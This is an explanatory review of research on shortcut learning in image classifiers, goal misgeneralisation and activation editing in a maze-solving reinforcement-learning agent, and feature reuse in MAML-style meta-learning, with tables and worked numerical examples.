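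If one layer were responsible for a shortcut, engineers could fix it by retraining only that layer. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) tested whether shortcuts are confined to particular layers by dividing networks into six blocks of layers and training different blocks on different data. Their clean version of Waterbirds had random backgrounds, and for the skewed version they replaced 127 of every 128 images with one in which the background matched the bird. A ResNet-18 trained only on clean data misclassified 2.1% of clean test images, while one trained only on skewed data misclassified 18.2%, so the shortcut accounts for 16.1 percentage points of extra error.

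The researchers then trained mixed networks, in which the early blocks learned from one version of the data and the later blocks from the other. The table shows the share of the extra error that remained, calculated from their ResNet-18 results. The sixth block is the head.

| Number of early blocks | Early blocks clean, later blocks skewed | Early blocks skewed, later blocks clean |
|---|---|---|
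| 1 | 93% | 1% |
| 2 | 82% | 2% |
| 3 | 63% | 2% |
| 4 | 36% | 5% |
| 5 | 0% | 33% |

When the whole body learned from clean data, training the head on skewed data added almost no error. Training only the head on clean data removed two thirds of the extra error when the body had learned from skewed data. A body trained with a strong shortcut therefore still computes useful features of the birds, and much of the extra error comes from the weight that the head gives to the background. This agrees with the experiment by Mummadi and colleagues, in which rescaling existing features restored most of a network's accuracy on blurred images.

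According to Tsoy and Konstantinov, the earlier blocks mostly encode the misleading cue, and the later ones mostly lose the features that matter. They also changed the training data of one block at a time, using CIFAR-10 photographs with a digit in the corner that indicated the class. Training one block on clean data never removed all of the extra error, and training one block on skewed data produced at most 10% of it. Some blocks mattered much more than others. In ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, training just the fourth block on clean data removed 76% of the extra error.

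Which blocks were important also depended on the cue. Networks encoded the digit in the corner fairly early. When the cue was a person's gender, which had become a shortcut for hair colour, they encoded it mostly in the fifth block. A repair that targets the same layers in every network is therefore unlikely to work well.

### Following a cue through the layers

The experiment with mixed networks shows where a shortcut arises during training. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) study what happens to a cue while a trained network processes one image. They use activation patching. At each layer separately, they replace the activations at the cue's location with those from a matched image that lacks the cue, such as the same bird on a different background, and record the class score.

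The result is a measure called withdrawability:

W = (original score − score after the swap) / (original score − score without the cue)

Suppose the network gives "waterbird" a score of 8, and removing the water from the image lowers it to 5, so the water cue adds 3 points. If swapping the activations at an early layer also lowers the score to 5, W = (8 − 5) / (8 − 5) = 1, and the swap removes the whole effect. If the swap at a later layer lowers the score only to 7.4, W = (8 − 7.4) / (8 − 5) = 0.2, so by that layer 80% of the effect no longer depends on the activations at the cue's original location.

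Wang and Lu also measure locality, the share of the difference between the two images' activations that is still at the cue's location. In 80–89% of cases, locality fell before withdrawability did, so for a few layers the cue's influence had spread but a swap at the original location could still undo most of it. They call it lock-in when withdrawability falls below a threshold and stays there for several layers. They tested a convolutional network (ResNet-50) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) on Waterbirds and on UrbanCars, where a car's type correlates with both the background and a second object.

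| Network and dataset | Cases with lock-in | Typical start, as a fraction of the network's depth | Gain in worst-group accuracy from correcting before lock-in rather than after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 90.8% | 0.61 | 7.4 points |
| ViT-B/16, Waterbirds | 93.1% | 0.57 | 8.6 points |
| ResNet-50, UrbanCars | 86.2% | 0.66 | 6.1 points |
| ViT-B/16, UrbanCars | 89.4% | 0.62 | 7.0 points |

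They used these measurements to train a correction that chooses a layer for each image and fills in the activations at the cue's location. Averaged over both networks, it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 75.8% to 93.8%, compared with 91.0% for group DRO. But this correction uses the cue's location in every test image, which group DRO does not need.

Removing a cue from the photograph changes the classifier's score, and the method considers only cues for which this is true. The paper's subtitle, that classifiers keep using cues after their removal, refers to cues that are swapped out only after earlier layers have passed their information to other locations, so they still affect the score.

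Some spreading of the cue's influence is inevitable, because each position in a later layer of a convolutional network depends on a larger area of the image, and a transformer exchanges information between patches. In Huang and Chang's counting transformer, replacing one object's activations in the last layers likewise left the answer unchanged. Wang and Lu conclude only that the cue's influence can no longer be withdrawn from its original location, not that it is irreversible. The method can trace only shortcuts that an auditor already suspects, because someone must know the cue, mark its location and supply a matched image without it.

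### Can an auditor recognise a shortcut?

Audits usually assume that people can tell a shortcut from a legitimate cue. For example, *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues, 2021) defines a confounding feature as one that a person would clearly rule out. This definition works well for the source tag, since people know that copyright text has no bearing on whether an image shows a horse.

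It is harder to say whether a network should use the hospital as a cue. Pneumonia was about 28 times as common in the Mount Sinai X-rays as in those from the NIH, so it was reasonable to expect it more often at Mount Sinai, as a doctor might. Using the hospital becomes a mistake when the network is applied to X-rays from Indiana, or when a doctor takes its score to describe only the patient's lungs. Whether a cue is a shortcut therefore depends on how the network is used. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". Because people may want a medical system to do better than human judgement, as they also concede, a cue that no doctor uses could be a shortcut or a discovery.

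Researchers also disagree on the formal definition of a shortcut. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, find three definitions in use. A shortcut may be a feature that fails when conditions change, one whose correlation with the label is not causal, or one that tiny changes to the image can reverse. A feature can meet one definition but not another. The background in Waterbirds, for example, meets the first but not the third, because no tiny change to the image turns a forest into a lake.

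Their own definition, for two-class tasks, compares two features on images where they disagree. They prove that if some feature is always right, any classifier that makes mistakes relies on a shortcut relative to that feature. Almost every real network would fail an audit by that standard, so an auditor would have to ask how much a network relies on a cue and whether this matters for the intended use.

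### What a clean audit establishes

An audit that finds no shortcut is little evidence about cues it did not test. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes an audit of four collections of chest X-rays using detectors for particular cues. A collection counted as containing a shortcut if the detector for that cue could tell X-rays with COVID-19 from those without it better than chance. The detectors found differences in sharpness and contrast in one collection and none in the other three, which could still contain shortcuts for which nobody had built a detector.

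DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, warn that even tests on external data, such as scans from another hospital, cannot ensure that a system relies on signs of disease. If the training and test hospitals both use portable scanners for their sickest patients, for example, a network that recognises portable scans could do well at both.

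Heatmaps can also miss shortcuts. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, point out that averaging maps over a dataset can hide a cue that affects only some images. They instead group images with similar maps. But their method tests for a known attribute, such as a patient's sex, and requires a comparison network trained on data in which that attribute is roughly balanced. Heatmaps would also be poor at finding a camera trace, because it can cover the whole image.

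A test that finds no change in a network's answers is most informative when the auditor has altered one named cue and nothing else. Suppose an auditor replaces the backgrounds of 300 randomly chosen bird photographs and no answer changes. The auditor can then be 95% confident that the same replacement would change fewer than about 1% of answers on photographs from the same source. The test would not show whether the network relies on traces left by the camera, or how it would behave on photographs from another source.

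## What does a maze-solving agent pursue when its goal is moved?

When a network controls actions instead of labelling images, a fault like shortcut learning can make it go competently to the wrong place. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained convolutional networks to steer a mouse through mazes to cheese that was always in or near the top right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse often ignored it and went towards the corner. Other researchers later studied one of these networks, first by observing its behaviour and then by editing its activations.

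### The agent and its training

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a network with 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters. The network takes a 64-by-64-pixel picture of the whole maze and outputs a probability for each of five actions: up, down, left, right and staying put. It has no memory, so each choice depends only on the current picture.

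The agent was trained by reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error that makes actions more likely if they led to reward. Reaching the cheese earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode. Training lasted 200 million steps in 100,000 randomly generated mazes, and the cheese always lay somewhere in the top right 5 by 5 squares. The mazes have no loops, so only one direct path connects any two squares.

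Langosco and colleagues trained 15 networks like this, with cheese regions ranging from a single square to 15 by 15 squares. Networks trained with larger regions were better at finding cheese placed anywhere in the maze, but they still used location as a cue unless the region was quite large. This preference for the corner is surprising because an agent that simply went to the corner square would usually miss cheese placed in a 5 by 5 region, so training rewarded following the cheese itself.

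### A wrong goal or a lost skill

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. It occurs when an agent still acts capably in new conditions but earns little reward, apparently because it is pursuing something other than the reward it was trained on. An agent that gets stuck or wanders at random has instead lost its skill.

To make the distinction precise, they compare two explanations of a path τ. In the first, the path comes from an agent with some goal R. In the second, it comes from a "device", a fixed rule d for choosing actions that has no goal:

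p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

Here η is the prior probability of each goal or rule. A network's goal has misgeneralised if its reward is low and p_agent is larger than p_device, on average over its paths. The researchers calculated both for a small grid in which the possible goals were the accessible squares. In the table, a lower number means the explanation makes the path more likely.

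| Path | −log p_agent | −log p_device | Probability that a goal explains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in the training layout | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to where the goal used to be | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Gets stuck when the start moves | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The method works on this grid, but someone has to list the possible goals first, and the calculation soon becomes infeasible in larger environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also points out that the definition doesn't specify how low "low reward" must be.

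Sometimes the training doesn't determine which goal is the right one. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 cases. Ritter and colleagues used the same conflict between shape and colour to test image models, which favoured shape, but this agent usually favoured colour.

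### When does the mouse go for the cheese?

In many mazes the cheese lies on the way to the corner, so the mouse's path doesn't show which of the two it is heading for. Mini and colleagues therefore sampled 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 that had cheese outside the training region and a decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these, so it often followed the cheese to unfamiliar places.

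The researchers then used logistic regression to predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese. This method multiplies each distance by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. A negative coefficient means a longer distance makes success less likely.

Such coefficients can mislead if the distances are correlated. Suppose the cheese is 4, 8 and 12 steps from the decision square in three mazes, and the straight-line distance is always half of that: 2, 4 and 6. Suppose also that the attraction of the cheese is −4, −8 and −12. Three formulas fit these numbers perfectly:

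- −1 × steps
- −2 × straight-line distance
- 1 × steps − 4 × straight-line distance

The third formula seems to show that a longer walk makes the cheese more attractive. Real distances are not perfectly correlated, so one formula will fit best, but a little noise can determine which.

In the maze data, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese had a correlation of 0.886 with the straight-line distance between them. Some of the other distances were almost interchangeable. For example, the number of steps from the cheese to the top right square had a negative coefficient on its own but a coefficient of +1.142 in a regression with five other distances.

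Mini and colleagues repeated the regression on 2,000 random divisions of the data and kept only the distances whose coefficients never changed sign. Three remained:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right square
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

All three distances had negative coefficients when used together, and they predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy. Always predicting "reaches the cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time, so using the distances removed about 38% of that baseline's errors.

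The group's first analysis included a fourth factor, the distance from the decision square to the 5 by 5 training region. Its coefficient was positive, which seemed to suggest that the mouse was more likely to go to the cheese when the decision square was further from the corner. When the distance was the only factor, it had a negative coefficient and predicted no better than the baseline. The researchers concluded that the positive effect was a statistical artefact.

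The evidence for the three remaining factors varies in strength. Leaving out the distance from the cheese to the corner reduced accuracy to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the other two reduced it by less than a percentage point, probably because those two carry much of the same information. The number of steps also has experimental support. When the researchers edited mazes to lengthen the walk to the cheese without changing the straight-line distances, the mouse became far less likely to go for it.

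The evidence for the straight-line distance from the decision square is weaker. In a second sample of 10,000 mazes, leaving it out made no difference. Mini and colleagues also ran the regression on 13 of the 15 networks. The coefficients for the other two factors were negative in all 13, but the coefficient for this one was negative in nine, zero in three and positive in one. If the effect is real, a simple preference for quick reward cannot explain the mouse's choices, because such a preference would depend on the number of steps to the cheese and not on the straight-line distance.

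### Editing the location of the cheese

One layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations. Mini and colleagues looked at these grids and found 11 channels that were active at the cheese's location and changed when the cheese moved.

An activation map can track the cheese without affecting the mouse's choices. *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (2024) trained linear probes on a modified version of the network to detect cheese at one particular square. The probes were almost perfect after just the first convolutional layer, which is unsurprising because the cheese is visible in the input image.

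The researchers therefore replaced the activations of the 11 channels with those from a different maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, the replacement should affect the agent's choices only when the cheese is in a different place in the other maze. In 200 mazes, the replacement changed the most likely action at the decision square 40% of the time when the cheese was in a different place and 11% of the time when it was in the same place. The channels carry the cheese's location, but the 11% suggests that they also carry something else.

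Mini and colleagues found that setting just one of this layer's 32,768 activations, in channel 55, to +5.5 often sent the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze. They measured reliability as the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct step on the direct path to the target. Averaged over all target squares in 13 by 13 mazes, this was 0.647 for channel 55 alone and 0.695 for weaker edits to all 11 channels. At 0.647 per step, the mouse has only about a 1% chance (0.647¹⁰) of following a ten-step path exactly, although it can still arrive after a detour. Targets far from the usual path to the corner were harder to reach. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits, so the network must have other ways of detecting cheese.

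A different edit makes the mouse ignore the cheese. The researchers computed a "cheese vector" by taking the difference between the network's activations in a maze with cheese and in the same maze without it. They subtracted this vector from the activations at every step. Across 100 mazes, the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03. Adding the vector instead had almost no effect.

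This asymmetry suggests that the vector affects whether the network detects the cheese, not how strongly the network pursues it. If the network already detects the cheese, a stronger signal adds nothing. The vector worked in other mazes only if their cheese was within about two squares of the original position. The edits fit a simpler reading of the 11 channels than that of Mini and colleagues, who describe them as representing a goal. In this reading, the channels encode where the cheese is, and other parts of the network determine how the mouse responds.

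### Direction channels in the last convolutional layer

A small independent project looked for the source of the mistake closer to the output. It compared two mazes that differed by a single wall, so that the path to the cheese led up in one and right in the other. Several channels in the last convolutional layer responded very differently to the two mazes. Channel 121 was strongly active when the path led up, and channel 73 when it led right.

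These channels reliably indicated the direction of the cheese only when it was in the training region. The author selected mazes in which the mouse stood on the decision square and channel 73 was strongly active. With cheese in the training region, the path to the cheese led right in 98% of these mazes. With cheese elsewhere, it led right in only 33%, and in most of the remaining mazes the path to the corner led right instead. The mouse went right 98% of the time in both cases. Later layers therefore seem to treat the channel as a signal to go right, even when going right leads to the corner instead of the cheese.

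Setting channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes with cheese in the bottom right corner raised the share in which the mouse found the cheese from 40% to 52%. This shows that the channel influences the mouse, but it is not a general fix, because going up is usually a mistake in these mazes. Disabling 16 important channels in another maze changed the output a lot, but the mouse would still have gone to the cheese, so the information about direction must be spread over many channels. The project covered one network, and its author checked only two of the channels on large sets of random mazes.

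### Several goals or a set of direction rules?

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues. The channels in the last layer suggest a simpler description, in which the network has learned many rules of the form "when this pattern appears, go up" and adds up their outputs. In training, the paths to the cheese and to the corner usually started in the same direction, so rules that confused the two reduced the reward only slightly.

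Both descriptions explain the choices at decision squares. The mouse finds its way through unfamiliar mazes in which the path can begin in any direction, so a rule as simple as "go up and right" is not enough to explain its behaviour. The network must somehow use the walls to work out a route, and the direction channels may only carry the result. In that case, both descriptions could be correct, with the middle layers representing locations and layers near the end representing directions.

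A master's thesis summarised in *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target?* found a division of this kind in a smaller convolutional agent that collects three coloured keys and a gem. Linear probes on a middle layer identified the current target with 99.3% accuracy. Probes for the direction of movement did best on a later layer, but reached only 67.3%. The same channels responded to all four objects, at a different average level for each. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer changed the agent's first choice from the blue key (93% of trials) to the green key (94%). Channels dedicated to one target, like the cheese channels, may therefore be found only in agents that never have more than one target.

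Two experiments could help distinguish between the descriptions of the maze agent. The first would keep the edited activation in channel 55 fixed and rearrange the walls so that the path to the activation's location begins in a different direction. The agent's first move should change with the walls if the network treats the location as a destination, and stay the same if the activation merely triggers a rule such as "go left".

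A second test would check whether the agent behaves consistently along a route. Because the network has no memory, researchers can place the mouse on every square and read off its next move. An agent that prefers nearby cheese should keep heading for the cheese once it has turned towards it. In one published example, the mouse goes to the top right from only three squares above the cheese. If such reversals were common across thousands of mazes, they would be evidence against the agent having stable goals.

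Langosco and colleagues used an experiment like this to settle a similar question about an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game, with the coin always next to a wall at the right-hand end. The agent could have learned to go to the wall or to go right. When they made the wall permeable, the agent walked through it and kept going right in all 114 cases.

The evidence so far favours a mixture for the maze agent. Editing a location can send the mouse to places it would not normally visit, which is hard to explain with fixed directions alone. But calling this a "goal" implies more consistency than anyone has demonstrated. In some mazes, the mouse goes to neither the cheese nor the corner.

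### Training against the wrong goal

The obvious remedy is to move the reward during training. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. But this requires someone to know which correlation to break, and group DRO has the same requirement for classifiers.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied a method that searches for the informative levels automatically. Ordinary training maximises average reward, so rare levels have little effect. If the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of mazes, an agent that always goes to the corner still averages 0.99 out of a possible 1, and training may well stop there.

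Their alternative uses regret, the difference between the best possible reward on a level and the reward the agent gets. An adversary, a second part of the training program, picks levels with high regret, and the agent learns to reduce its regret on them. For the agent that always goes to the corner, regret is 0 when the cheese is in the corner and 1 when it is elsewhere, so the adversary should choose levels with the cheese outside the corner. They prove that if training comes within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret, the agent's average reward is within ε of the best possible for any mix of the available levels. They also prove that ordinary training has no such guarantee when informative levels make up a share of ε or less.

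The experiments used three grid worlds: a maze with cheese usually in the corner, a maze with cheese usually on a dish, and a maze where the agent collects keys to open chests. In the corner maze, the ordinarily trained agent pursued the wrong goal until about 10% of levels were informative, while all the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%. The strongest version was robust in all three worlds at every nonzero proportion tested, down to 1 in 100,000.

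However, that version calculated the best possible reward exactly, which is rarely possible outside simple mazes. A practical version has to estimate it from the best result so far. In the world with keys and chests, one method that used such estimates did worse than ordinary training. The approach also assumes that the adversary can find or create levels where the two goals differ, and that the reward is correct on those levels.

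*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the broader question of whether one can predict an agent's behaviour in new environments from how it was trained. It compares agents from over 100 training pipelines, each tested in more than 250 unfamiliar environments.

### Studying agents like animals

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, applied methods from research on animal behaviour to agents that have more choices than one in a maze with a single piece of cheese. Their environment, ForageWorld, is a grid of 96 by 96 squares, of which the agent sees only 9 by 11 at a time. The agent has to eat, drink, sleep and avoid predators, and it earns reward for keeping its health, food, water and energy above half. Food runs out locally, so the agent has to leave and come back later. Unlike the maze agent,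 it has a memory, a recurrent layer of 512 units.

The researchers recorded every position, action and internal state in arenas the agent had not seen in training. At first the agent moved outwards in widening loops, much as some insects search, and later it took direct routes back to places where it had found food. To find out how it chose among these places, they fitted a regression to its choices 50 steps before each meal. The agent tended to return to places it had visited recently and where it had seen more cows, which it eats, and to avoid those where it had met more predators. Nearby water made no difference. As with the maze regression, these are associations, and the study did not edit the arenas to test each factor separately.

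Simmons-Edler and colleagues also trained linear decoders to read the agent's past and future positions from its memory. The decoders did better than chance as far as 50 to 100 steps in either direction, which the researchers interpret as evidence of memory and planning.

The abstract attributes the planning-like behaviour purely to "emergent dynamics", which seems too strong for the information about position, because the researchers also trained the agent to output its own position. Without that training objective, the decoders did no better than chance, and the agent performed worse in large arenas. Decoding the agent's future position also does not show that it uses a plan, since its current heading or habits could make that position predictable.

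Studies of a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, provide stronger evidence of planning. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that the network represents sequences of future moves and that these influence its actions. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) examines a 40-by-40 level that the network could not solve because the activations representing its plan faded after 10 to 15 squares. When the researchers edited the weights so that these activations spread further, the network solved the level.

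## How much does a meta-learned network learn from new examples?

A meta-learner's accuracy on a new task depends on what it learned in training and on what it learns from the support set. The support set can contribute less than the phrase "learning to learn", often used to describe meta-learning, suggests. In MAML, Finn and colleagues' method for learning starting weights, most of the network hardly changes on a new task. Some training conditions can produce a meta-learner whose predictions don't depend on the support set at all.

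### MAML's two loops

MAML's inner loop adapts the starting weights θ to one task b by gradient descent on the support set. With a single step, the adapted weights are

θ_b = θ − α ∇S_b(θ)

where S_b is the loss on the task's support set and α sets the size of the step. The outer loop measures the loss Q_b of the adapted weights on the task's queries, adds up these losses over a batch of tasks, and changes the starting weights to reduce the total:

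θ_new = θ − η ∇ Σ_b Q_b(θ_b)

Here η is the step size of the outer loop. The gradient is with respect to θ, so computing it requires backpropagating through the inner step. After training, only the inner loop runs.

For example, suppose the model is a single number θ, which starts at 0 and should match a task's target. The loss is the squared error, and both step sizes are 0.1. Task 1 has the target 3, so its gradient is 2 × (0 − 3) = −6 and the inner loop gives θ₁ = 0 + 0.6 = 0.6. Task 2 has the target −1, so its gradient is 2 and θ₂ = −0.2.

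At the adapted values, the query losses have slopes of 2 × (0.6 − 3) = −4.8 and 2 × (−0.2 + 1) = 1.6. Raising θ raises each adapted value by only 0.8 times as much, because the inner step undoes a fifth of the change. The outer gradient is therefore 0.8 × (−4.8 + 1.6) = −2.56, and the new starting value is 0 + 0.1 × 2.56 = 0.256. Further rounds bring θ to 1, halfway between the two targets.

### Rapid learning or feature reuse?

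*Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (Raghu, Raghu et al., 2019) tested two explanations of why MAML works. In rapid learning, the starting weights are set up so that a few steps of gradient descent (the inner loop) produce very different features for each task. In feature reuse, the starting weights already compute features that suit new tasks, and the inner loop barely changes them.

The head has to change under either explanation, because its first output may stand for dogs in one task and aeroplanes in the next. The explanations differ only about the body, which had four convolutional layers in these experiments.

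The researchers trained networks with MAML as usual, then froze some of the layers at test time so that the inner loop could adapt only the others. The table shows accuracy on 5-way miniImageNet tasks, where guessing gives 20%.

| Layers frozen at test time | One example per class | Five examples per class |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 63.1% |
| First | 46.5% | 63.0% |
| First two | 46.4% | 62.6% |
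| First three | 46.3% | 61.2% |
| All four | 46.3% | 61.0% |

Adapting the body adds 0.6 percentage points with one example per class and 2.1 points with five. The five-example gain is larger than the variation between training runs (about half a point), so the body does seem to learn a little when given more examples.

### Comparing a layer before and after adaptation

Raghu and colleagues also measured how much each layer's output changed in the inner loop, using two measures of similarity.

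Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) compares two versions of a layer by running the same images through both. It finds a weighted sum of units in each version such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across the images. It then repeats this for further pairs of sums and averages the correlations to give a score from 0 to 1. Doubling a unit's output doesn't lower the score, because the weights can compensate.

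Centred kernel alignment (CKA) calculates how similar the layer's activations are for each pair of images, before and after adaptation, and measures how well the two sets of similarities agree. It also runs from 0 to 1. For example, if the activations for two photographs of dogs are close together and far from those for a photograph of a car, and remain so after adaptation, CKA stays high.

All four layers of the body scored above 0.9 in CCA, while the head scored below 0.5. CKA and the distance the weights moved showed the same pattern. The body was already this stable a third of the way through training.

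Pairs of MAML networks trained from different random seeds had a CCA similarity of only 0.51, so a CCA score above 0.9 is good evidence that a layer has changed little. A high CKA score is weaker evidence, because the same pairs scored 0.83 on CKA.

### Removing the inner loop

If the body hardly changes, MAML may not need to adapt it at all. Raghu and colleagues tested two simpler methods:

- ANIL (almost no inner loop) adapts only the head, in training as well as at test time.
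- NIL (no inner loop) takes a network trained with ANIL and removes the head at test time. It then classifies each query by its similarity to the support images, as a matching network does.

| Method | Omniglot, 20-way 1-shot | Omniglot, 20-way 5-shot | miniImageNet, 5-way 1-shot | miniImageNet, 5-way 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 93.7% | 96.4% | 46.9% | 63.1% |
| ANIL | 96.2% | 98.0% | 46.7% | 61.5% |
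| NIL | 96.7% | 98.0% | 48.0% | 62.2% |

ANIL was also 1.7 times as fast as MAML in training and 4.1 times as fast at test time. It earned at least as much reward as MAML on three simulated control tasks.

NIL's weights do not change when it receives the support set, which it uses only as labelled reference points. Everything else it uses comes from the training tasks. On these benchmarks, a method that Finn and colleagues designed for fast adaptation therefore does no better than comparing images by fixed features.

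The head still matters during training. Raghu and colleagues trained the same body in several ways and tested each version with NIL's comparison rule on 1-shot miniImageNet tasks. Features from MAML scored 48.4%, those from an ordinary classifier 39.7%, and those from a network with random weights 32.9%. A network trained on all the tasks at once, without adapting to any of them, scored 26.5%. This is probably because the same class had different labels in different tasks, so without adaptation the labels were close to random.

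### Why fixed features can be enough

Goldblum, Reich and colleagues (2020), in *Unraveling Meta-Learning*, looked for what distinguishes meta-learned features from ordinary ones. They measured how tightly the features of each class cluster:

ratio = spread within classes / spread between classes

The numerator is the average squared distance of an image's features from the mean of its class. The denominator is the average squared distance of the class means from the overall mean.

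Suppose the features are single numbers, with class A at −6 and 6 and class B at 4 and 16. The class means are 0 and 10, so the ratio is 36 / 25 = 1.44. If the support set contains the 6 from class A and the 4 from class B, a class A query at −6 is nearer to class B's example and gets the wrong label. If class A were at −1 and 1 and class B at 9 and 11, the ratio would be 0.04 and any choice of support examples would give every query the right label.

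Goldblum and colleagues studied methods that keep the body fixed while adapting to a task. On miniImageNet, one of these, MetaOptNet, had a ratio of 1.29 and a 1-shot accuracy of 62.6%, compared with 3.13 and 56.2% for the same architecture trained as an ordinary classifier. Adding a penalty on the ratio to ordinary training raised the accuracy to 59.4%, so tighter clusters seem to cause part of MetaOptNet's advantage. Training with the penalty took 7.4 hours, compared with 88 for MetaOptNet.

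The explanation does not extend to MAML. After training on 1-shot tasks, its ratio was 3.94, worse than the 3.35 of an ordinary classifier with the same architecture. Yet MAML's features beat ordinary ones in the comparison by Raghu and colleagues. Either something other than tight clusters makes MAML's features useful, or the results conflict because the two groups used different networks.

### When new tasks need new features

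In both Omniglot and miniImageNet, the test classes come from the same source as the training classes, so features that suit the training classes will probably suit the test classes too. Raghu and colleagues note that other datasets might give different results.

*Meta-ticket* (Chijiwa, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2022) gives a mathematical reason why MAML's body is stable. When the inner step is small, θ_b is almost equal to θ, so the outer gradient is almost the ordinary gradient at θ. Outer-loop training stops when this gradient is close to zero. The support gradient must then be close to zero too, so the inner loop has almost no gradient to follow.

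This argument holds only if the gradient vanishes for each task separately, but training just makes the average gradient vanish. In the example with targets 3 and −1, training stops at θ = 1, where the two tasks have gradients of −4 and 4. These gradients cancel in the outer loop, but each still moves the model in the inner loop. So for the argument to work, one set of features must be close to ideal for every training task, which is much more plausible when the tasks are similar.

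Miranda, Wang and Koyejo (2021), in *Does MAML Only Work via Feature Re-use?*, built tasks for which re-using features should not be enough. Each task was to imitate a small random network, and these networks differed much more in their bodies than in their heads. Measured as 1 minus CCA, the change in the bodies of MAML networks had been about 0.1 on miniImageNet. On the new tasks it was always above 0.12, and in one case it was 0.36. With an unlimited supply of tasks it was 0.44, but those tasks used sine waves instead, so the increase may not come from the number of tasks.

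MAML can therefore change its features when that helps on its training tasks. But these were small networks that predicted numbers rather than classifying images. A large change in features also doesn't prove that it improved the predictions. Freezing the body, as Raghu and colleagues did, would test whether it did.

### Adapting only the body

*BOIL* (Oh, Yoo and colleagues, 2020) changed the method instead of the tasks. Its inner loop adapts the body and leaves the head fixed, which is the reverse of ANIL. If the head's first output stands for cats in the current task, the body has to change until pictures of cats produce the features that output responds to.

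The table shows 5-way 5-shot accuracy for a 12-layer ResNet. TieredImageNet, like miniImageNet, is a subset of ImageNet.

| Trained on | Tested on | MAML | ANIL | BOIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet | miniImageNet | 68.5% | 68.5% | 70.5% |
| miniImageNet | tieredImageNet | 71.7% | 71.9% | 71.9% |
| miniImageNet | Cars | 43.5% | 45.1% | 49.7% |
| Cars | miniImageNet | 34.4% | 35.0% | 45.9% |
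| Cars | Birds | 35.9% | 35.1% | 43.3% |

BOIL has a clear advantage when the test images differ from the training images, but little or none otherwise. Its features also change during adaptation, as intended. Oh and colleagues removed the head of a four-layer network and classified miniImageNet queries by similarity to the class averages. BOIL's accuracy rose from 32.0% before adaptation to 64.6% after it, while MAML's was 64.6% before and 64.5% after. Nearly all of the change in BOIL was in the last convolutional layer, so even BOIL reuses its earlier features.

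The table probably overstates how much changing the features helps. In the four-layer networks trained on miniImageNet and tested on cars, BOIL scored 50.6% and ANIL 46.6%. But ANIL scored 49.6% once the researchers removed its head and compared features directly, which closes three quarters of the gap. When the networks were tested on miniImageNet, the same step closed 90% of the gap. Much of ANIL's disadvantage in these two comparisons therefore came from a poorly adapted head, not from its fixed features. Oh and colleagues also say that their settings suited BOIL better than its rivals, though BOIL still scored higher when each method had its best settings. The gap of about 11 points for networks trained on cars and tested on miniImageNet may be harder to explain this way.

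*Meta-ticket* reaches a similar conclusion using a different method, which keeps the network's random starting weights and learns only which connections to remove. The network's body then changes more on each new task than it does with MAML. Chijiwa and colleagues report accuracy up to 15 points higher than MAML-based methods across different kinds of image, although their method often does worse with small networks on easy tasks.

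MAML's body barely changes on new tasks, even unfamiliar ones. In the four-layer network, its features classified cars with 47.7% accuracy before adaptation and 47.5% after. But the claim that the body doesn't need to change is well supported only for benchmarks whose new tasks resemble the training tasks.

### Meta-learning or pretraining?

If fixed features are enough, an ordinary classifier might supply them with less computation. *Benchmarking for Practice* (2025), a study of classifying crops from satellite data, summarises earlier comparisons. Tian and colleagues found in 2020 that, on natural photographs, training a new head on a frozen, pretrained body beat several meta-learning methods. A 2023 study found that MAML tends to do better than pretraining when the data are very diverse. This fits the results above, because diverse tasks are less likely to share one good set of features.

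*Is Meta-Learning Out?* (2025) argues that the usual comparison is unfair. An ordinary classifier learns to distinguish all the training classes at once, while a meta-learner distinguishes only a few at a time, so the classifier uses more labelling work even when the images are the same. The paper limits both methods to the same amount of label information and proves a tighter upper bound on the error of meta-learning. A tighter bound does not guarantee a lower error, and someone who already has all the labels has no reason to give up the extra information.

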